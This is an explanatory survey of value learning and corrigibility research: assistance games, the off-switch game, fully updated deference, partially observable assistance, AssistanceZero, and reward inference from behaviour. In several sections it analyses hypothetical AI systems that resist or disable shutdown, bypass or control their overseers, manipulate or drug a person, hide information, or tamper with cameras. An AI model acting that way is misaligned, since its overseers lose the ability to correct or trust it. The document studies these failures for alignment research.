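Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the human acts as if she were alone, but acting that way can make her a poor teacher. Suppose she can make two items of office supplies, after which the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she does best on her own by making two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but a robot that understands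 her strategy will make 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The game is highly idealised. It assumes that the human has a single, unchanging utility function and knows what it is, and that the robot's prior is correct. To play optimally, the two would have to agree on their strategies before she sees θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say is clearly infeasible. Later work keeps many of these assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, still gives both players the same prior, so the human can work out what the robot believes after each of her moves. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that there is only one human. Impossibility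 theorems from voting theory then apply, and people may have a reason to mislead the robot about their preferences.

### Why an uncertain robot waits

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies shutdown using a very small assistance game. The robot is considering an action with utility U for the human, and only she knows U. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

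Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and let e be the chance that the human makes the wrong decision.

| Robot's choice | If U is 10 (0.8) | If U is −20 (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect human | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait for a human who may err | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 8 − 12e |

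With a perfect human, the robot does best by waiting. She will stop it only if the action would do harm, and it doesn't want to do harm either. The agents in the shutdown problem needed compensation for a press, but this robot needs none. In general, its incentive to wait for a perfect human is the smaller of two gains, one over switching itself off and the other over acting at once:

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

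Here the gains are 8 and 4, so Δ is 4. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

If the human errs with probability e, waiting is better than acting only while 8 − 12e is more than 4, so the robot stops deferring when e exceeds one third. A robot that already knows the action is worth 10 gets 10(1 − e) by waiting, so any chance of error is enough to make it act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot with no uncertainty about U will defer only to a perfectly rational human. Sometimes we don't want a robot to defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

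The robot waits because the human's decision depends on U. If she tossed a coin instead, e would be 0.5 and waiting would be worth 2, half as much as acting. People presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who allows the action with this probability:

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

With a larger β, the human makes worse decisions. If β is 10, she wrongly stops the good action 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12 per cent. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so the robot still defers. If β is 20, waiting is worth 3.9 and the robot acts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

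Designers might try to get more deference by making the robot less sure of itself, but this can make the robot less useful. Suppose they make it believe that its action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20, when the real probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The robot then expects acting to be worth −5. If the human errs more than a third of the time, the robot will switch itself off, giving up an action that is really worth 4 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that encouraging deference reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that asking does not reduce utility. If asking reduced it by more than 4, the robot in the table would not ask even a perfect human.

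### When the true utility function is missing from the prior

Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent uncertain about what is right will still resist when programmers try to correct the rule it uses to work that out. One example is the agent that drugs people to maximise their satisfaction. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) has a similar example, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

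A defender of assistance games can reply that their robot aims at whatever the human's utility function favours, rather than at satisfaction or paperclips, so an order to stop is evidence about its goal. But the robot can consider only the utility functions in its prior. If the designers of the robot in the table had left out the possibility that U is −20, the robot would be certain that U was 10 and would treat every attempt to stop it as a mistake.

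In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works through a programming error of this kind. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. The human recommends one of the two actions. In 10 per cent of games, the robot has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty robot therefore takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and learning more about θ doesn't help. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. Even if every other game were worth 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

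Carey then lets the human order a shutdown before the damage is done. The faulty robot ignores the order because it expects to gain by continuing. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it ignores the recommendation. Her utility is then 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach the same result by a route that avoids the place where the button works, the faulty robot will take it. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which works if the detour leaves the robot slightly worse off and fails if it leaves the robot even trivially better off.

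The theorems about deference do not cover these cases, because they assume that the robot updates correctly from a correct prior and reward function. Smitha Milli and colleagues propose another safeguard, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying permanently if its model predicts the human's orders badly. Carey imagines a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. To this robot, the human seems to order the same action every time, so its predictions appear perfect. After the trial, it stops deferring and does harm indefinitely.

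Carey's examples show that these failures are possible but not how often they would happen, and the one-in-ten chance of a sign error is an assumption. But people need a shutdown button mostly when something else has already gone wrong, so a button that works only if the prior and the reward function are free of critical errors gives little protection. Carey recommends a small module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks such a system could feasibly be described as an assistance game. The system would still have to meet much the same requirements as the agents in the shutdown problem.

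### Fully updated deference

An uncertain agent may also learn enough to stop deferring. Astral Codex Ten describes this argument as a reply by MIRI to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The article *updated deference* sets out the argument using the example of an AI considering three possible utility functions.

Suppose each of three functions is equally likely to be the right one. The AI can get 10 under any one of them and 0 under the other two, or 4 under all three by compromising. Humans know which function is right, and would get 6 under it if the AI were off. The AI can therefore expect about 3.3 from guessing, 4 from compromising and 6 from letting people switch it off. Being switched off is the best of these three options, but the AI could get 10 by staying on and working out from people's behaviour which function is right. If it can foresee this,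 it has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a similar limitation of the off-switch game, in which the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Suppose the robot in the table could instead disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action was good, and then decide. If finding out were free and reliable, the robot's expected utility would be 8. Waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot would prefer to disable the switch if there were any chance of human error.

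*updated deference* considers several ways to rescue the idea. One is to make the AI believe that watching people will not tell it which function is right. But the AI defers only because it expects people to pursue the right function, which means their behaviour must be informative. Another is to suppose that people do things that are fairly good under all the remaining functions, so watching them does not show which one is right. The AI could then probably find something even better under all of them. If no observation could reduce its uncertainty, it would maximise the average of the functions, which is the same as having a fixed utility function.

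The article largely accepts the objection that an AI that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs an off switch. If we had a prior that was sure to lead to the right utility function, we would only need to build an AI that used it. But if the prior leads to the wrong one, the AI will behave, once it has learned all it can, like an agent that was given the wrong utility function at the start, and it will also resist attempts to change its prior. The argument therefore depends on the same kind of error as Carey's, but adds that a capable AI might start to resist before it has finished learning. The article suggests that the right prior could be much simpler to write down than human values, though it reports that every formal proposal up to 2017 had quickly failed.

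An AI would have another reason to defer even if it had learned the utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot might know exactly what a person wants but lack a crucial fact that she knows, and so choose something she can see will be disastrous. An agent would see no value in correction only if it were confident in its knowledge and competence as well as its goal.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) examines an agent with this kind of confidence, whose goal he calls "settled". People's power to override such an agent can only make it less likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. If it values human welfare, it will not want to destroy humanity, but it may still want to control the few people who can override it. Suppose 800 people out of 8 billion have that power, and the agent gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Eliminating those people's welfare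 would reduce the total by one part in ten million, so the agent would do it if removing the override raised the total by more than that. This assumes that nobody else is harmed and that the most the agent could achieve equals the population's present total welfare, which Clark stipulates without evidence.

Clark leaves open whether AI systems will usually be like this. He says that people disagree about how common such agents are, and that nobody has tested whether AI systems are settled about their own competence. He also accepts that deference is better for an agent that is uncertain about its goal, provided its uncertainty is accurate and the people overseeing it are rational. The argument about fully updated deference is more pessimistic, because it gives a reason to expect an agent that starts out uncertain to end up treating its goal as settled.

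### When the human and the AI see different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that without this assumption, a robot with exactly the human's goal may act without letting her decide whether to switch it off, even if she is perfectly rational.

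In the example, the AI has code for deleting files on the human's computer. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. This gives an average of 1 over all four cases. The best strategy is for the AI to run old code without asking and ask only about new code. She then knows that any code she is asked about is new, so she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75.

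Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. Smaller improvements in what she knows or what it can tell her can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the AI's best strategy is to run one kind of code without asking. Allowing the AI to send one more message can also make it defer much less often. In each case the human does at least as well on average, but she gives up some control. An outside observer would find it hard to tell this AI from one that bypassed her for bad reasons.

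An assistant that shares the human's goal may even hide information from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, identify three reasons for this:

- The assistant may know something it can't say. If only the assistant knows which versions of a program will work on her computer, it may remove the others from the list she sees.
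- It may want to learn her preferences. If she has to choose between two similar computers, the assistant may make one look like a different type to find out which type she prefers.
- She may decide better with less information. In one example, a short summary tells her which of two commands is better, and a manual also tells her by how much. If she makes more mistakes when the difference seems small, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

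The first two reasons disappear if the human and the assistant can communicate freely, but the third does not. Emmons and colleagues also give an example where sharing a goal makes the assistant more open. The assistant turns error logging back on before installing software, so that the human will know if the installation fails. They contrast this with systems trained to win people's approval, which can have an incentive to hide errors.

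### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft experiment

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy worlds, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the human can see the plan. Both players gain 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 point for each incorrect placement or removal.

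Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO could build a house from a known plan, but it was little use as an assistant when the plan was hidden. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the human from building.

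Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In AssistanceZero, the network also predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

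Training takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers needed a simulated human. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared several models with these recordings. After ten minutes, people working alone had completed 80 per cent of the house on average. Models trained to maximise reward had completed at least 99 per cent but predicted people's actions poorly. A model that imitated the recordings predicted those actions well but had completed only 41 per cent. The researchers chose a model called piKL, which combines imitation with planning and had completed 75 per cent.

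They then tested several assistants with this simulated human on houses not used in training. Two of the assistants learned by imitation, which resembles the early stages of training a language model.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by simulated human | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
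| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer building actions with it than without it. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the rest.

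This is good evidence that an assistant can cope with very many possible goals. However, the researchers had the plan of every training house, so the network could learn from the right answers. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, which made the assistant's expectations about them roughly correct. Nobody tried to switch the assistant off, so the experiment does not test the claim that uncertainty makes machines accept shutdown.

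Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would have to work out the task, and another model that could see the task description would judge the result. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the user, because deception would gain it nothing if the judge could see that the task had not been done. But somebody would still have to write the task descriptions, and the judge would have to apply them correctly even when the assistant satisfied them in an unexpected way.

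## Inferring a utility function from unlimited data about behaviour

AssistanceZero could work out the plan of a house partly because its designers had a good model of how people build. Most assistance games similarly assume a formula for how the human's goal leads to her choices, including her mistakes. Suppose instead that a machine had data on everything a person would ever do, but no such formula. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls inferring what she wants from this data the "easy goal inference problem", and argues that nobody knows how to solve it.

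### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, in any reasonable representation, not necessarily a utility function. This is easier than real value learning because the machine has unlimited data and doesn't have to predict anything. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well and perform as well as experts, so he wants to know what else alignment would require. He thinks the problem remains open even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

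The difficulty appears when the machine has to do better than she does. Suppose the table covers her chess games. A machine that copies the table will play exactly as well as she does, blunders included. To play better, it has to infer that she was trying to win and that giving away her queen was a mistake, but the table doesn't mark which moves were mistakes. The machine therefore needs a model of her errors to decide which parts of her behaviour to keep, and Christiano considers that model the main part of the problem.

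In chess, we know what counts as winning, so we can identify the blunders ourselves. Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains like this, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. Researchers have usually modelled people as rational agents with random noise added, but real decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce. The most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may be "reproductive success", which is not the utility function we want to learn.

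The machine also cannot learn a model of a person's errors in the usual way, by selecting the model that best predicts her actions. A complete table of her behaviour already predicts them perfectly, and two error models can differ completely on which actions were mistakes while making the same predictions.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person using two functions. Her reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and measures what she wants. Her planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a complete rule for what she does. The planner contains all her rationality, her biases and her other failings. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour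 if:

p(R) = π

The machine is given a person's policy π exactly and has to infer her planner p and reward function R. But her behaviour does not rule out any reward function, because each one is compatible with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

A dieter leaves cake on the shelf when she shops but eats it when somebody serves it at a party. The table gives five interpretations that fit her behaviour, and the last column shows what would be best for her under each.

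| Reading | How she chooses | Reward in the shop: leave cake / buy it | Reward at the party: eat cake / refuse it | What is best for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Highest reward | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Leave it, eat it |
| Anti-rational | Lowest reward | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Buy it, refuse it |
| Indifferent | Same actions whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Anything |
| Tempted | Highest reward, but eats any cake she is served | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Leave it, refuse it |
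| Tempted, reversed | Lowest reward, but eats any cake she is served | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Buy it, eat it |

Most of us would choose the fourth reading, in which she wants to lose weight and gives in to temptation. But all five readings predict exactly what she does, and a machine could recommend any possible combination of actions depending on which reading it adopted. With the anti-rational reading, it would fill her kitchen with cake. With the rational reading, it would help her do what she was going to do anyway, which is the mimicry Christiano describes.

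Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. Regret is the reward the machine loses by not following the best policy.

### Why simplicity does not help

A machine could choose among compatible pairs by favouring those with the shortest programs, as AIXI does with environments. Armstrong and Mindermann show, surprisingly, that this does not help.

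Suppose the shortest program for the dieter's behaviour is a million bits long. Any compatible pair must be at least about that long, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. The first three readings are barely longer than this. A programmer could build the rational one by taking the program for her behaviour and adding a few lines that give a reward of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational reading adds two minus signs to this, and the indifferent one needs only a planner that ignores the reward function. If a more sensible reading took 10,000 extra bits to describe her weaknesses, a learner that used AIXI's weights would practically rule it out.

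A sensible reading and its reverse are also about equally simple. Changing the sign of the reward function and making the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones adds almost nothing to the program's length. So even if a machine reached the fourth reading in the table, it would have no reason based on simplicity to prefer it to the fifth.

Both results depend on the programming language. A language could use a single character for the correct reading, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language in which simple operations such as changing a sign have short programs. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalising programs that take longer to run does not remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function alone does not remove it either, since each of the first three readings already has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function.

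Their claim that a sensible reading is longer than the trivial ones is a conjecture. Proving it would take an exact definition of "sensible", which would already solve most of the problem. Instead they argue that such a reading would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is for her and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's judgement may change with the order of the questions. Separating the dieter's goals from her mistakes therefore requires adding information that her behaviour does not contain.

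People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what is worth wanting and what counts as approximately rational, and that they did not get these from observation alone. They compare this conclusion to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. A machine would also need such assumptions, though Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few would be enough for it to learn the rest from data.

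Even a machine with a sensible view of someone's goals might have a reason to manipulate her. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that she wants to be healthy, but sees a 1 per cent chance that she wants whatever she ends up doing, even after somebody has manipulated her. Left alone, she achieves the best possible score for health, 0.5. The machine could instead drug her into pursuing something trivial, which she would achieve completely, while slightly harming her health. If this scored 1 on the unlikely goal and 0.499 on health, its expected value would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499 = 0.504, so the machine would drug her. If she were not fully rational to begin with, the machine could increase the expected score even without the unlikely goal, by overriding her decisions so that she pursued health perfectly.

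### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study a machine that already knows how the person's goal leads to her behaviour. Even with this knowledge and unlimited data, several reward functions usually fit, but the differences between them may not matter. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) what the machine wants to calculate, such as the best policy. The data are good enough if, for every pair of reward functions:

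f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Rescaling the rewards is harmless, as it was for the walker's utilities. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 at the gym and 0 everywhere else. Under the new function R′, the dieter gets an extra reward of 9 when she enters the gym. If she leaves at the next step, she loses 10, which is 9 discounted to the step when she entered. If she stays longer, she also loses 1 for each extra step, and the changes still cancel out. Watching her go to the gym could never distinguish R from R′, but a machine choosing actions for her would do equally well with either.

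Random mistakes can make a person's preferences easier to infer. Researchers often apply the off-switch game's formula for human error to the difference in value between two courses of events, A and B. If β is 1, someone who chooses A 73 per cent of the time values it 1 unit more than B, and someone who chooses it 88 per cent of the time values it 2 units more. A person who never made mistakes would choose A every time in both cases, so her choices would reveal only that she ranks A above B. The walker's two sets of utilities showed that a ranking is not always enough. However, the extra information from mistakes depends heavily on the formula being right.

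Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they consider are good enough for calculating the best policy, as long as the machine acts in the environment the data came from. In a new environment, the remaining ambiguity can matter a great deal. Suppose a diet drink leaves a dieter satisfied half the time and hungry half the time. One reward function gives 2 for satisfied and 0 for hungry, and another gives 0 for satisfied and 2 for hungry. The drink averages 1 under both, so she would treat it the same way under either. If the manufacturer changes the recipe and the drink always leaves her hungry, it is worth 0 under the first function and 2 under the second.

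They prove that this problem is general. If an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, then for any average value you choose, some reward function fits the old data and gives the action that value. The theorem covers a wide range of data, including the behaviour of a perfectly rational person, but it requires rewards to depend on both the action and its outcome. Data from several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity, but would not necessarily reduce the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce a person's behaviour in any number of environments.

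### Assumptions about mistakes

One response to the theorem is to specify the mistakes people make. Many researchers have modelled people as discounting the future exponentially, meaning each day's delay reduces the value of something by the same proportion. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting often fits people's behaviour better. In a simple version, the value of something t days away is its full value divided by 1 + t.

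Suppose the dieter values a slice of cake at 6 and the health benefit of refusing it at 10, and she would notice the benefit a day after the party. A week before the party, the cake is worth 6/8 = 0.75 to her and the benefit is worth 10/9 = 1.11, so she plans to refuse. At the party, the cake is worth 6 and the benefit is worth 10/2 = 5, so she eats it. Exponential discounting cannot explain this change of mind, because the benefit always comes one day after the cake, so their relative value never changes. A machine that assumed hyperbolic discounting could recover the numbers 6 and 10 from her behaviour. It would still need to assume that these numbers, rather than the discounted ones she acted on at the party, represent what she really wants.

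Other models concern how people plan. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues describe a system that models people as planning a little, acting, and then planning again. It can therefore infer a goal from a failed attempt as well as a successful one. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of human error from data, separately from the goal, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

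No model of human behaviour will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask whether a small mistake in the model can cause a large one in the inferred reward. If it can, a mostly accurate model may be of little use. They derive conditions for how far a person may depart from each standard model before the inference goes wrong. They also describe earlier experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced the errors. A model can also be wrong about a person's options. If cake was the only food at the party but the machine's model includes salad as an option, the machine will infer that the dieter prefers cake to salad. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such mistakes can sometimes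 be catastrophic.

### Richer data and narrower targets

Asking the dieter what she wants would add no data, because the lookup table already contains everything she would say. On the rational reading, the reward function gives 1 for saying that she wants to lose weight, and she still wants the cake. The machine can treat her words as evidence about her goal only if it assumes that she usually means what she says and knows what she wants. Most people would accept this assumption, which is much smaller than a complete theory of human error, but it is only roughly true, since people often fail to notice their own biases.

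A language model trained on what people write about one another would probably also call the dieter tempted rather than anti-rational. It would have learned to reproduce people's normative assumptions. This is useful, but a model that imitated people accurately would also reproduce their disagreements and their mistakes about themselves.

Data about how a person's brain works through a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These goals are opposites in this situation, but her action fits both. We could tell which goal she has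 by looking at how she made the decision, if we could recognise which part of the calculation represented her chance of winning. But the parts of a brain aren't labelled the way variables in a computer program might be.

People may also be reacting to a false picture of what is happening. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a machine that predicts what cameras will show and searches for plans whose predicted results people like. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people regardless of what was really happening. The machine's model of the world might include the tampering while the people watching were unaware of it, so more records of their reactions would not reveal what they would think of the real situation. Finding that out would require connecting the machine's model to things people care about, which is again the problem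 of finding diamond in an agent's model of the world.

Some researchers would give the machine a narrower task than learning everything a person values. It could infer goals only in domains where a simple model of error works, or choose actions by predicting what she would do or approve of. Researchers can check these predictions against what she does, but they could not detect by experiment that they had extracted the wrong values. But a machine that imitates her will not do better than she can, and doing better was the reason for inferring her goal. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that when a preference is unclear, the machine should try to preserve the person's ability to choose, even if this predictably satisfies her preferences less well. For the dieter, that might mean telling her in advance that the party will have cake and letting her decide.

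### Which simplified problem to study first

Researchers have disagreed about whether to start with the easy goal inference problem or ontology identification. One forum discussion was about a proposed machine that would infer a person's utility function in terms of her own model of the world, then translate it into the machine's model, much as de Blanc's agent translates its old goal into a new model. The machine's designer had separated ontology identification from the problem of human error so that he or she could study ontology identification on its own.

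A critic thought this was the wrong way to divide the problem. He expected any solution to goal inference to deal with ontology identification, but he expected solving ontology identification to do nothing for goal inference. He thought MIRI's reasoning was roughly that ontology identification is a reasonable way into the larger problem because any solution must deal with it. He concluded from the same premise that solving a special case does not matter much. He admitted that both patterns are common in computer science and that he had no general rule for telling which applied.

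The author mostly agreed about how the problems were related, but gave two reasons for working on ontology identification anyway. It would be useful for machines with concrete physical tasks, which need not learn human values, and there seemed to be no promising way to work on goal inference directly. The critic accepted the second point but did not think it helped. He suspected that the easy goal inference problem had no well-defined answer, in which case researchers should avoid any approach that depended on solving it. By the end, the author was more inclined to look for approaches that avoided ontology identification. Another participant defended such problems as a way to understand intelligence in general mathematically, whether or not they were part of the alignment problem.

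Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports the critic's point that a perfect translation between two models of the world would not show whether the dieter wanted the cake. But this is no reason to postpone work on ontology identification, because a machine that correctly inferred that she wanted to be healthy would still have to identify what in its own model corresponds to her health.

### Whether there is a utility function to find

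So far we have assumed that a person's preferences are the right thing to infer. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think this is far from obvious, since some people are sadists or sociopaths. A machine that learned a sadist's preferences perfectly would have solved the easy goal inference problem, but we would not want it to act on those preferences.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues go further, arguing that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people and, like Eckersley, that some values may have no common measure. The dieter may care about her health, enjoying herself and being a good guest without having a fixed rate for trading one against another. If so, the numbers 6 and 10 describe a choice she made at one party, and a machine that used them to plan the rest of her life would be relying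 on an exchange rate she does not have. The paper also disputes the usual reply that rationality requires her to have one. It proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Such a system would need to know how a good assistant responds when someone on a diet asks for cake, rather than the dieter's utility function.

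## Experiments that hide a known reward function from the learner

Nobody can look up what a dieter really wants and check whether a machine has inferred it correctly. Experimenters get round this by choosing a reward function in advance, such as the score in a video game, and hiding it from the learner. A program called a simulated judge consults the hidden function to answer the learner's questions, such as which of two attempts was better. The learner estimates a reward function from these answers and optimises its estimate. The experimenters then use the hidden function to score the learner's resulting behaviour.

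Hiding a known reward function lets experimenters measure how far the learner has gone wrong, but it avoids the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The experimenters wrote the judge, so they know how its answers depend on the reward, and they usually give the learner a roughly correct formula for that relationship. Their experiments can therefore show what happens when a learner has a limited number of answers and then optimises hard, but not whether a machine could separate a person's goals from her mistakes.

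### Atari games and simulated robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this design on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks, all of which come with a reward function. Some agents trained on the true reward, some on answers from a simulated judge, and some on answers from people, mostly contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task. For each answer, the person or simulated judge picked the better of two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The simulated judge always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

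A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment and adding up the rewards in each clip. To predict how likely the judge was to prefer a clip, Christiano and colleagues put the difference between the two totals into the off-switch game's formula for human error, with β set to 1. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. As the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward, the judge kept comparing new clips of its behaviour.

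On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 simulated answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned function rewarded behaviour that usually led to true reward later. On all but one task, answers from people were between half as useful as simulated ones and equally useful. On the other task they were more useful, because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

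Atari was harder. With 3,300 simulated answers, the agents matched or came close to the results of training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, but they never matched them in Space Invaders or Breakout. The paper gives conflicting counts of simulated answers for Atari, with 350 to 1,400 in one place and up to 5,500 in another. In most games, training on 5,500 answers from people worked about as well as training on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on people's answers never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, training on people's answers worked better than training on the true reward. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely receives a reward, but people gave it credit for getting closer to the car in front. Each result with people comes from a single run, so small differences may be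 due to chance.

The hidden reward also let researchers detect a failure. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. The learned function had captured only part of the true one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives the ability to check a learned reward against the true one, along with the speed of simulated answers, as reasons for using Atari games. When Christiano and colleagues used 900 human answers to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, they had no true reward function to check against, so they had to judge the backflips by watching the robot.

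### A gold reward model in place of people

Language models usually have no equivalent of a game score. A program can compute a verifiable reward for some tasks, such as writing code that passes a unit test, but not for most of what people ask. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimise the language model against it. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, and optimising against it for long enough can make the answers worse, a problem called overoptimisation.

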